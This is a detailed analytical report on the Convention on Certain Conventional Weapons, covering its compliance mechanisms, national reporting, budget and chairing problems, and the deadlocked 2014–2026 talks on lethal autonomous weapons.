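Before the First Review Conference, the ICRC complained of a "total lack of implementation mechanisms" and passed on ideas from a symposium on mines that it had held in Montreux. Some were modest, such as putting legal advisers in every headquarters down to brigade level and printing legal warnings on weapons' packaging. Others would have given outside bodies more power to investigate. Additional Protocol I already provided for a fact-finding commission, but it could investigate only with the consent of the states involved. The participants thought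 the commission would work better under the CCW if it had an automatic right to look into possible violations. Another idea was a new supervisory body that could receive reports and complaints and carry out its own investigations.

The participants doubted that governments would accept a court with compulsory jurisdiction, since no humanitarian treaty had one. The ICRC also thought an international criminal court unlikely in the near future, though governments agreed to create one four years later.

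At the conference, non-aligned governments kept inspections out of the mines protocol. The remaining compliance rules are in two articles of the amended text. Article 13 sets up a yearly conference of the parties and requires each party to submit a report beforehand. Article 14 requires each party to prevent and punish violations by its people or on its territory, to issue military instructions, and to train its forces. The parties must also consult each other about any problem in applying the protocol, directly or through the UN Secretary-General.

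The duty to punish covers people who, in an armed conflict and in breach of the protocol, wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians. An officer who leaves a minefield unmarked therefore falls outside it until a civilian is killed or seriously injured, and even then a prosecutor would have to show that he acted wilfully. The state that laid the mines would normally run the trial. The Montreux participants had wanted compulsory criminal penalties but conceded that governments usually ignored similar clauses in the Geneva Conventions. Article 14 sets no deadline for answering a request for consultation and no next step if the talks fail.

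### From a committee to a decision

These two articles applied only to mines. In 2001 Mathews argued for putting compliance rules into the umbrella text, where one set could cover every protocol. Otherwise the parties would have to amend each protocol in turn, including one they had already amended. This is an advantage of the umbrella form, but the parties have hardly used it.

South Africa proposed extending the mines articles to the whole Convention, while the European Union also wanted a way to establish facts. The United Nations' *Compliance* (2005), a paper by the chair of the talks, combined the two proposals. All parties would have had the duties in the mines articles, and those that wanted more could also have accepted a compliance committee.

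The committee would have started work once twenty states had accepted it. A state with a complaint would first have had to try to settle the matter with the accused government. If that failed, it could have submitted its evidence to the committee, whose elected experts would have decided by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. They could have inquired into an alleged grave breach, drawn up a plan for the state to follow, or issued a formal statement of concern. But the committee could have heard complaints only against states that had accepted it.

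The chair's plan thus made enforcement optional, like the protocols. A government that expected accusations would presumably have stayed out. Even so, twenty willing states would have had a body that could establish facts about any of them, and other states might have come under pressure to join.

By October 2006, the proposal no longer included the committee, and the main question was whether to adopt the remaining rules as an amendment or as a decision of the conference. The UN's legal counsel had considered an amendment the most appropriate form. The conference's incoming president advised in the United Nations' *Report of the President-designate on the Issue of Compliance* (2006) that governments would agree more easily on a decision and would not accept wider powers for the experts. Unlike an amendment, a decision could cover every party at once, but it has less legal weight because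 it leaves the treaty text unchanged.

### How the 2006 mechanism works

The Third Review Conference adopted the compliance decision on 17 November 2006, as Reaching Critical Will reported at the time. The president had presented the United Nations' *Draft Decision on Compliance* (2006) less than three weeks earlier, and it sets out the procedure in detail.

Each party reports to the Secretary-General on what it has done to teach the rules to its forces and civilians, meet technical requirements, pass laws and cooperate with other states. The Secretary-General circulates the report to all parties, which can discuss it at a meeting.

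A party with a concern about its own conduct or another state's consults the other parties, either directly or through the Secretary-General. The draft also allowed "other appropriate international procedures". In UNODA's summary of the adopted version, *CCW Compliance Mechanism*, "voluntary" replaces "appropriate", which makes clear that nobody can force a government to use these procedures.

The last element is a pool of experts. Under the draft, each party may nominate one impartial expert for each protocol's field. When a government asks for help, the Secretary-General consults it and picks one or more of these experts. They write a report with their views and any recommendations, and the government that asked pays for the work unless others volunteer the money. Any other party can ask the Secretary-General for a copy of the report.

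A party may call on the pool of experts only about its own obligations. A government that believes its neighbour has dropped incendiary bombs on a town can ask the neighbour for an explanation, go through the Secretary-General, or raise the matter at a meeting that works by consensus, but it cannot send the experts. The neighbour could invite them, but it has little reason to pay for a report that its accuser can then request. The pool suits a government that is unsure how to carry out a rule, such as how to clear old munitions, but it is of almost no use against a government that is breaking a rule on purpose.

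UNODA gives no example of a party requesting an expert or opening a consultation. Some may still have done so, since governments can consult privately.

### What the reports contain

The most recent figures are for the amended mines protocol. According to the list in the United Nations record, 68 of its 107 parties (64%) had reported by the yearly conference in November 2025. Of these, 46 met the 31 March deadline, and Spain's report arrived five days before the conference.

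All the major military powers in the protocol reported, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. Most of the 39 parties that did not report are small or poor countries, so they are more likely to have lacked staff than to have been hiding something. South Africa also did not report, although it had once proposed extending these reports to the whole Convention.

Of the 91 parties to Protocol V, 66 (73%) were reporting states, according to the United Nations record of the 2016 review conference. That total may include governments that reported once and then stopped.

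UNODA collects the reports under the 2006 mechanism in a database that is generally open to the public, but the database's page doesn't show what share of governments report. The review conferences of 2011 and 2016 both told the chair of the annual meetings to encourage more governments to report, so reporting was presumably poor. Poor reporting matters most for Protocols I, III and IV, which have no reporting rules of their own.

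A mines report has up to seven forms, covering training and public information, mine clearance, technical requirements, legislation, international cooperation, "other relevant matters" and data for a UN mine-clearance database. None specifically covers how many mines a state owns, where it laid mines during the year, or alleged violations, though a government could volunteer such facts under "other relevant matters". Governments with little to add can send a summary sheet, as six did in 2025.

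Some parties do not share their full reports with the others. In 2025, South Korea, the Maldives and Mauritius shared none of theirs, Cabo Verde shared only one form, and Iraq withheld its form on mine clearance.

Filing on time is also weak evidence of compliance. Russia and Ukraine both filed by the 2025 deadline, during a war in which both have used anti-personnel mines. Experts met for two days that September to review the protocol's operation, including matters arising from the reports. The conference held only one plenary meeting and could not agree on its agenda.

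### Who does the checking in practice

Outsiders do most of the checking. Human Rights Watch and other campaign groups interview survivors, identify weapon fragments and work out where videos were filmed. Campaigners also publish a yearly survey of mine use. UN bodies sometimes appoint an inquiry, as they did after the 2008–09 war in Gaza. Journalists can obtain admissions that no treaty procedure would have produced, such as the Pentagon's statement to the BBC about white phosphorus in Fallujah.

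This kind of evidence can show what exploded, where, and whom it hurt, and sometimes who fired it. It seldom shows what the attacker intended, because the army holds the relevant records and can refuse to release them. Investigators also depend on access, so a village without phones or visitors may never appear in their reports. An accused government can also dismiss a campaign group as biased, particularly when the group wants a stricter treaty.

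A UN inquiry has more authority, but its members also need access and documents, and its findings do not oblige the Convention's parties to act. In 2016 the parties noted concerns about a growing number of reports of incendiary attacks on civilians. The United Nations record shows that they condemned any such attacks but did not name a state. Under the consensus rule, an accused party could have blocked any text that named it.

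### Do breaches show themselves?

Some people argue that a ban on use needs no verification because an army cannot use a weapon in secret. A state can hide a stockpile for years, but an attack leaves craters, wounds and witnesses. The argument is stronger now that so many civilians carry cameras. Inspections would also cost money and expose military secrets, so governments might refuse to join.

Public scrutiny works well for a napalm raid on a city. But under many of the Convention's rules, an attack can be public while the facts that make it illegal stay hidden.

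| Rule | What outsiders may see | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| No fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Wounds that look empty on an X-ray | The fragments, and proof of the weapon's primary effect |
| No air-dropped incendiaries among civilians | Fires, remains of the bomb, video | Proof of who dropped it and what its makers designed it for |
| Fences and signs around hand-laid mines | A missing fence, once someone goes there | The army's records and its reasons for leaving |
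| Limits on scattered mines that stay live | Live mines after 120 days | The number scattered |
| No transfer of blinding lasers | Almost nothing | Company or customs records |

It is hard to check whether an army has kept the rules on scattered mines because only the army knows how many it scattered. The protocol allows no more than one in 1,000 to remain live after four months. If a clearance team finds 20 live mines at that point, that is twice the limit if the army scattered 10,000, but within the limit if it scattered 20,000. Inspectors could, however, have tested the mines before the war.

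Visible injuries also reveal a breach too late to protect the people injured, and they do not settle the dispute when the accused government denies the facts. When 46 states raised Russia's conduct in Ukraine in 2024, the Convention had no body that could decide between them and Russia. Similarly, the parties welcomed the fact in 2016 that there had been "no confirmed use" of blinding laser weapons, but they have never given anyone the job of confirming whether such weapons have been used.

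## What staff, money and meetings does the Convention have?

The Convention has no organisation of its own. An Implementation Support Unit of two officials in Geneva does most of its daily work. The parties created the unit in 2009, 26 years after the Convention entered into force, and placed it inside the UN disarmament office (UNODA), which handles the unit's accounting, logistics and personnel. Both posts are fixed-term and in the middle grades of the UN's professional staff, according to the CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Rapport de l'Unité d'appui à l'application* (2025).

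The unit registers delegates, advises the diplomats who chair meetings, and helps them draft final documents. It also runs the website, follows up on unpaid bills, and writes to governments that have not joined. In the year to September 2025, it supported three annual conferences, two expert meetings on the protocols, and ten days of talks on autonomous weapons, plus four informal consultations between sessions. It collects the parties' annual reports and offers to help write them, but it has no power to investigate what they contain.

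In 2006 the parties agreed on a sponsorship programme to help delegates from poorer countries attend meetings. Governments pay for it voluntarily. A steering committee of donors runs it with help from the support unit, and the demining centre GICHD deals with the delegates. The unit also looks for candidates in under-represented regions and in states outside the Convention. In 2025 it briefed sponsored delegates during both sessions on autonomous weapons.

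The programme matters more than its size suggests, because a government must attend a meeting to object to a text or propose changes. Even so, 43 of the 128 parties did not take part in the annual meeting of November 2025.

### What a year costs

In 2025 the parties' bills for the Convention came to $1,362,200, an average of about $10,600 each. The table gives the main cost estimates for 2026, which was busier because of the review conference. CCW's *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) gives the costs of staff and the review conference, and CCW's *Estimated Costs Preparatory Committee meeting for the 2026 Seventh Review Conference* (2025) gives the cost of the preparatory meeting.

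| Item | Days | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Support unit staff | All year | $620,900 |
| Experts on autonomous weapons | 10 | $325,400 |
| Review conference | 5 | $299,100 |
| Preparatory committee | 3 | $99,400 |
| Conference on amended Protocol II | 1 | $88,400 |

These items add up to about $1.43 million. The total leaves out four days of smaller meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war.

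Extra negotiating time is cheap. CCW's *Estimated Costs 2026 Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025) puts the cost of 15 days of talks on autonomous weapons at $442,700 and 20 days at $560,000, so each day beyond the tenth costs about $23,500. Doubling the length of the talks would have cost the average party less than $2,000, so if the talks are too short, cost is unlikely to be the reason.

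The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has around 500 staff and spends roughly €80 million a year, more than fifty times the CCW's budget. Its inspectors monitored the destruction of its members' declared chemical weapons and still visit chemical plants. Unlike the CCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans possession, so the OPCW has stocks and factories to inspect.

### When parties do not pay

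The Convention's eleven articles do not mention money. Two later agreements, the amended mines protocol and Protocol V, divide the cost of their conferences among their parties and any other states that take part. They use the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for the different membership, so rich countries pay more than poor ones. The Convention's own meetings follow the same practice. The UN's regular budget covers none of these meetings and the UN does not hold them on credit, so if too little money arrives, even the parties that have paid lose their meetings.

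In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference set up the expert group on autonomous weapons and gave it ten days of meetings for 2017. The UN cancelled the first five days, planned for August, because the Convention did not have enough money. The group first met in November, almost a year after the parties created it.

Brazil owed the most. It was probably not trying to obstruct the talks, since it later spoke for 42 states that wanted to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Governments short of money at home may pay small foreign bills late. But a late payment can delay a negotiation as effectively as an objection, and the government does not have to defend it in a meeting.

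The parties adopted remedies over the next few years. In 2019 they created a working capital fund from voluntary contributions to keep the support unit running while the unit waits for payments. The fund held $407,504 in September 2025, enough to cover the unit's staff for about eight months. In 2021 the Sixth Review Conference adopted a five-year budget and a set of financial measures, annexed to CCW's *Final document of the 6th Review Conference* (2022). Under these measures, the estimate for the mines conference includes a 5% contingency, according to CCW. The support unit also reports each year on what meetings actually cost and how much the parties have paid.

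Payment is now fairly good. By 31 August 2025, the parties had paid 91.4% of that year's bills. They still owed $117,469 for 2025 and $169,049 for earlier years, which together almost equal the cost of the five-day review conference. The support unit asks governments to pay at the start of the year, because contributions that arrive late in the year cannot pay for earlier meetings.

Parties still disagree about spending priorities. At the preparatory committee in September 2026, the American delegate praised the 2021 reforms and said that sound finances were "not the burden of a few", according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, 2026). Russia also called for full and timely payment, but wanted the support unit's staff contracts funded first. If money ran short, this would protect the unit's two officials,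 and meetings would be cut instead.

The five-year budget ends in December 2026. The experts on autonomous weapons received a new mandate in November 2026, and their work in 2027 and 2028 depends on a later budget.

### A meeting without a chair

The Convention had enough money for its annual meeting in November 2025, but for months nobody would chair it. Such posts rotate among regional groups, and it was the Non-Aligned Movement's turn. In September the non-aligned, Western and Eastern European groups each told the support unit that it could not find a candidate, according to the Convention's *Final report* (2025).

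On 17 October the non-aligned group nominated Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, Uganda's deputy permanent representative in Geneva, on two conditions. The meeting would last one day instead of three and deal only with the decisions needed to continue work in 2026, and it would have no general debate, though governments could submit papers. The parties accepted by a silence procedure, under which a written proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

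The final report gives no reason for the shortage of candidates. Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, finds the shortage unsurprising after the procedural disputes at earlier meetings. This is convincing, because an ambassador who took the job could expect to spend the meeting on a dispute over who may speak, with little chance of settling it.

On 12 November, delegates went straight to the draft final report and finished in 31 minutes. They approved the 2026 calendar and its main cost estimates. The original programme gave the secretariat time on the second day to present the financial outlook and the support unit's work, according to CCW (2025). Nineteen working papers replaced speeches, so governments could record their views but not question each other about them.

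At the meeting, the parties also had to arrange the presidency of the 2026 review conference. The Eastern European group gave up its turn, and the parties passed the post to the non-aligned group, which could not find anyone either. The Western group nominated the Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, on 17 June 2026, and the parties endorsed him a week later, less than five months before the conference opened.

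The conference also cancelled some of its formal sessions because of the dispute over procedure, and the talks ended after four in the morning following hours of argument over a few words, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The parties had budgeted almost $60,000 for each day of the conference. They probably saved little by cancelling sessions, since the UN still had to provide rooms and interpreters for informal talks.

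The umbrella design did not cause these disputes. The Biological Weapons Convention, a single treaty without optional protocols, has the same problem. According to CBW Events, which tracks chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, Russian objections to how observers take part limited that treaty's annual meetings after its 2022 review conference to little more than the formal decisions needed for the next year. The member states of both treaties decide by consensus, and each treaty's small support unit cannot continue substantive work alone.

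### What separate protocols cost to run

Amended Protocol II and Protocol V each have a yearly conference, a meeting of experts, officers, national reports and cost estimates. The Convention has its own annual meeting and a separate report on compliance. The 2026 calendar had seven different meetings, lasting 23 days in total.

The membership changes from one meeting to the next. On 11 November 2025, 65 of the 107 parties to the amended mines protocol attended its conference. Six other parties to the Convention came as observers because they had not accepted that protocol. Uganda was one of them, and the next day its ambassador chaired the meeting of the whole Convention. The UN has to calculate cost shares separately for each group of parties.

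Each conference also needs people to run it. The mines conference had a president from Argentina and vice-presidents from China and Slovenia, and it had to assign four posts to regional groups for the following year. These posts are harder to fill when few ambassadors want them. Small delegations, which may have one diplomat for all of disarmament, have to prepare for each meeting separately.

The protocols have their own budgets but still depend on the umbrella treaty. The mines conference decided that its experts would meet for two days in 2026 but left the dates to the Convention's annual meeting. If no one had agreed to chair that meeting, the conferences on mines and explosive remnants of war would have had no dates for 2026 either.

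The other three protocols have no yearly conferences, so they cost almost nothing to administer. But governments that want to discuss incendiary weapons have to find time on the Convention's own agenda.

Separate treaties would probably cost more. UNODA's *Financial status of assessed contributions pursuant to Article 14* (2025) estimates the cost of the Mine Ban Convention's five-day meeting in December 2025 at $642,600. A UNODA statement with the same title gives $476,600 for the cluster munitions treaty's four-day meeting that September. The CCW's one-day mines conference cost $88,400, which is less per day than either. The comparison is rough because the meetings differ in length and paperwork, but sharing one support unit and holding conferences in the same week saves money. The main burden of separate protocols is on the diplomats who have to chair and attend the meetings.

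### The case for a small institution

A small institution costs little, so governments have no financial reason to leave. Most of the practical work happens outside the Convention. The American delegate said in September 2026 that the United States had spent over $385 million in the previous year on work such as clearing unexploded munitions, more than 280 times what all the parties together owed the Convention for 2025. A larger secretariat would add little to such programmes unless the parties also gave it money for mine clearance.

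The Convention can also survive deadlock. In 2025 the parties had to agree for only half an hour to keep it going for another year. The mines conference could not agree on its agenda or rules of procedure, yet it adopted its cost estimates for 2026 and arranged the next presidency. A long budget dispute would have done more harm to an institution with hundreds of employees.

But the parties can keep the Convention running without using it to settle disputes. Their 2025 meetings kept the meeting schedule intact but left disputes about compliance unresolved. The OPCW can do more during a political dispute, partly because its members can vote. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The CCW's support unit could not take on such a task without consensus among the parties.

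The small institution does best with new subjects. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 without first having to set anything up. They also added improvised explosive devices (homemade bombs) to the work of the mines experts, who compare ways of detecting and disposing of them. France told the preparatory committee that this work should continue and develop.

However, this speed depends on agreement. The parties could start these discussions because nobody objected, but the proposals for talks on incendiary weapons failed, even though a few days of meetings would have cost very little. The lack of permanent specialists is another weakness. The support unit recommends outside experts and writes briefing papers, but its two officials cannot test weapons or follow every technical development. Delegations have to bring that knowledge themselves, which favours governments with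 large armed forces and research budgets.

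## Why have the talks on autonomous weapons not produced a protocol?

The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. By the end of 2026 they had an agreed description of these weapons and a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but they had never agreed to negotiate a protocol.

### From "discuss" to "elaborate"

The wording of each mandate shows how far the most reluctant governments would go at the time.

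| Decided in | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions" that the weapons raise | Informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 |
| 2016 | Build on those meetings in a formal expert group | Eleven guiding principles in 2019 |
| 2022 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | A report in May 2023 |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | An agreed set of elements in September 2026 |
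| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Due by 2028 |

The first two entries come from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2022 wording is a translation from the French record in United Nations (2023). After 2022 the verbs hardly changed, but their object changed from "measures" to "elements of an instrument" and then to the instrument itself.

The 2019 guiding principles are not binding. One of them, which the Russian newspaper Kommersant quotes, is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Even Russia and the United States could accept this principle, since it leaves open how much a machine may do.

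The next step failed in 2021. The group's Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, drafted a report for that year's review conference, but some delegations, especially India's and Cuba's, objected to most of it, so he could only issue it as his own summary. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, this left the conference with little of substance to build on. The conference did not agree to negotiate, and gave the experts ten more days of meetings in 2022.

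Governments then put forward competing plans. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a document of "Principles and Good Practices", while ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, proposed a roadmap to a new protocol, as documents collected by Reaching Critical Will show. In 2023 fourteen states submitted a complete draft protocol called Protocol VI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

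The November 2023 mandate left open the choice between these plans. According to the CCW record, it called for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and for "other possible measures". The Dutch government's briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this a "carefully crafted formula". Supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, and opponents could treat them as advice.

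### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He kept a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised after each round of comments. On the last day, 4 September 2026, he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. The delegates adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, although its official date is the 4th.

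The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) gave a working description of an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets, or if an army could use it without killing anyone.

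Delegates had argued over this description for years. Some feared that a narrow definition would leave most of the weapons unregulated. In September 2025 Austria warned that a poor definition, adopted only to reach consensus, could damage the subject "for decades or even centuries", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus.

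Before the adoption, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the final paragraph, according to the United Nations' machine transcript of the session. The description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose, the kind that leaves smoke shells outside Protocol III. Under the new description, a government could not exclude an attack drone by calling it a surveillance aircraft.

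The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". Suppose a commander sees six tanks on a road and sends drones to destroy those six. People have chosen the group, so the drones appear to fall outside the description of autonomous weapons. If the commander instead tells the drones to attack any tank they find in a valley, the drones select the targets and count as autonomous weapons.

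The report says that armed forces need "control and human judgement" to comply with humanitarian law when they use these weapons. It lists supporting measures, including steps against bias in the systems, and affirms that accountability cannot pass to a machine. An earlier draft had asked for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, a phrase that Australia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and others supported, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

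The Red Cross welcomed the principle but told the preparatory committee a few days later that the report mostly repeats general rules and gives developers and soldiers no specific guidance. Such guidance might limit how long a drone may search for targets, or over how large an area.

Türkiye accepted the text on conditions that weaken it further. Its delegate stated for the record that the words "control and human judgement" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Türkiye interprets every "must" in the report as referring only to states' existing obligations. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

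### What they removed

Several provisions were removed in the final days. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and traceable if investigators can later reconstruct why it chose a target, which would help them establish who was responsible. The text also refers only to humanitarian law, while the draft covered all of international law.

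Other governments listed further losses from the text at the preparatory committee, whose sessions the United Nations also transcribed by machine. Ireland cited the duty to repeat a legal review after someone modifies a system. Norway cited a rule that a person must authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Brazil said the text no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

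Human Rights Watch attributes the changes to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria said only that "a few delegations" had made last-minute demands. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. The American delegate said some of the gaps were there because the group had run out of time to agree on when states should review modified systems. None of these accounts links each deletion to a particular government.

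WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs. But nearly every government that regretted the cuts still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### What governments said they wanted

Press accounts of the November conference disagree about where several military powers stood. The Guardian, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, listed France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the states that wanted a non-binding agreement, and China among those that supported a protocol or were open to one. The states' own statements are more cautious. The table shows what their delegates said in September 2026, mostly at the preparatory committee.

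| State | Position on the next mandate |
|---|---|
| Russia | The group should remain a forum for discussion; no new prohibitions or restrictions |
| United States | A multi-year mandate with more sessions and technical subgroups; wording left open |
| China | A "mutually acceptable mandate"; continued development of rules |
| France | Could be a mandate to negotiate, but France would work towards any that wins consensus |
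| Germany | Further work on "a meaningful instrument" |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that builds on the report and keeps broad support |
| India | Enough time to continue deliberating; no stigma for new technology |
| Israel | Continued discussion under whatever mandate the parties choose |
| Türkiye | No step towards a binding instrument |

France and Germany, but not the United Kingdom, were also among the 44 states behind the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, which supported moving to negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. Their support for negotiations does not contradict the Guardian's account, because governments can negotiate either a political declaration or a treaty. In September, neither France nor Germany said whether the result should be binding.

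China's position is the hardest to establish. Its September statement is consistent with either a protocol or a declaration. In October it abstained in a UN General Assembly committee vote on a resolution calling for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called China's approach "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

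The committee approved that resolution by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. France, Germany and the United Kingdom therefore did not oppose the call for negotiations. The Assembly had already adopted resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025), but its resolutions cannot oblige the Convention's parties to negotiate.

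Support had grown inside the Convention too. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's parties, or 55% of its membership. South Africa, Mexico and New Zealand told the preparatory committee that renewing the old mandate would not be enough. Panama suggested halving the group's meeting time to five days a year if the parties did renew it. The Red Cross's delegate used about a dozen synonyms for "finished" to stress that the old mandate was over.

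### Five days in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026 and stopped before noon. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, began private consultations, but six hours later he still had no solution.

Because of the same dispute, the yearly conferences on explosive remnants and mines on 12 and 13 November had already ended without agendas. As in 2024, Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end and to avoid politics. It now also demanded that the whole observers' session stop if any party reported a breach, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to the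 conditions.

Delegates worked out the mandate behind closed doors. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations to produce a binding protocol within a year, according to Kommersant and the Guardian. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, while only about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Human Rights Watch also asked for a one-year mandate in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

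The United States proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument. Its delegate had argued in September that the experts would need more time for legal and technical detail, and that states should exchange information on how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the five-year plan, pointing out that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

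Løvold, who writes for the pro-treaty group Lex International, recorded how the text changed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
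| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Hardly anyone knew what a "framework protocol" would be, since the Convention is already a framework for protocols. By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had dropped their demand that it be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

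Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both got what they had sought. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans had sought a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts may be accurate, because a government that wanted a non-binding result could be flexible about the wording once Russia was blocking anything stronger.

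The final decision gives the experts until 2028 to write an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The procedural dispute also left no time for the conference's other main task, reviewing how the Convention and its protocols are working.

### An achievement or a missed opportunity?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu stressed that a binding instrument was still possible and urged governments to start work the following Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Thöni also called the decision an achievement because the parties had agreed to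 write an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion, Anews reported.

The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity and regretted that it had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate the conference did agree to "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, thought the parties had merely postponed the decision for two years.

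Nakamitsu and Thöni are right that the task has changed. The experts must now write an instrument by a set date, rather than list what one might contain. The verb "elaborate" also rules out less than the critics suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments completed it in 2024.

The critics have a better argument about the instrument's legal status. The cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, but the experts on autonomous weapons do not know whether they are writing one. Delegates who expect a declaration may accept strong wording and then refuse to make it binding. Others may weaken every sentence because they fear the text will become a treaty, and Türkiye's reservations in September suggest that this has already begun. Any party can still insist on a declaration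 in 2028, so the new mandate postpones the main dispute without making it easier to settle.

### What stood in the way

The consensus rule is the most visible cause. A clear majority supported the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and they would probably have won that mandate if the conference had decided by vote. The 70 parties that had publicly asked for negotiations make up less than two-thirds of the membership, but the October vote suggests that many more would have accepted them.

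The rule also affected the treaty's supporters. They could have rejected the weak text, as fifty states rejected the draft on cluster munitions in 2011. But the expert group's mandate was ending, and they evidently preferred to accept a weak new one than to risk having no talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention in 2027.

The consensus rule does not explain why anyone objected. For years, one plausible reason was that governments could not agree on how to describe the weapons. The American delegate said in September that a description had "long eluded us", partly because the technology was changing quickly and partly because it was hard to avoid covering too much or too little. This explanation is weaker now, because the parties had a working description ten weeks before the conference and Russia still refused to negotiate.

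The remaining disagreement about definitions concerns which weapons to ban. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). Norway acknowledged that governments still have to decide how much autonomy is acceptable. Defining the weapons by capability probably makes this decision harder for armed forces, because such a definition seems to include air-defence systems that can already fire at incoming missiles automatically. Negotiators could settle these questions, though, as they did with the disputed wording on lasers.

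The weapons' military value gives states a stronger reason to refuse a protocol. When the Pentagon looked for a need for blinding lasers in 1995, it found almost none. Russia told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" and could reduce harm to civilians. Several countries are developing them, and campaigners say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not on a large scale. India warned against rules that hinder research, and Türkiye put on record that the report does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

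But a military interest in autonomous weapons does not always lead a government to oppose a treaty, because it may also want limits on an enemy's weapons. The Guardian listed Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though drones are central to the war it is fighting. Stop Killer Robots also found that some sponsors of the 2025 joint paper had declared an interest in autonomous weapons.

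Opponents of a protocol usually give a legal reason. Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that nobody has shown a need for more rules, and that each state should decide how to keep human control. The first point is correct, and no delegation disputed it. Existing law already prohibits an army from releasing a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer.

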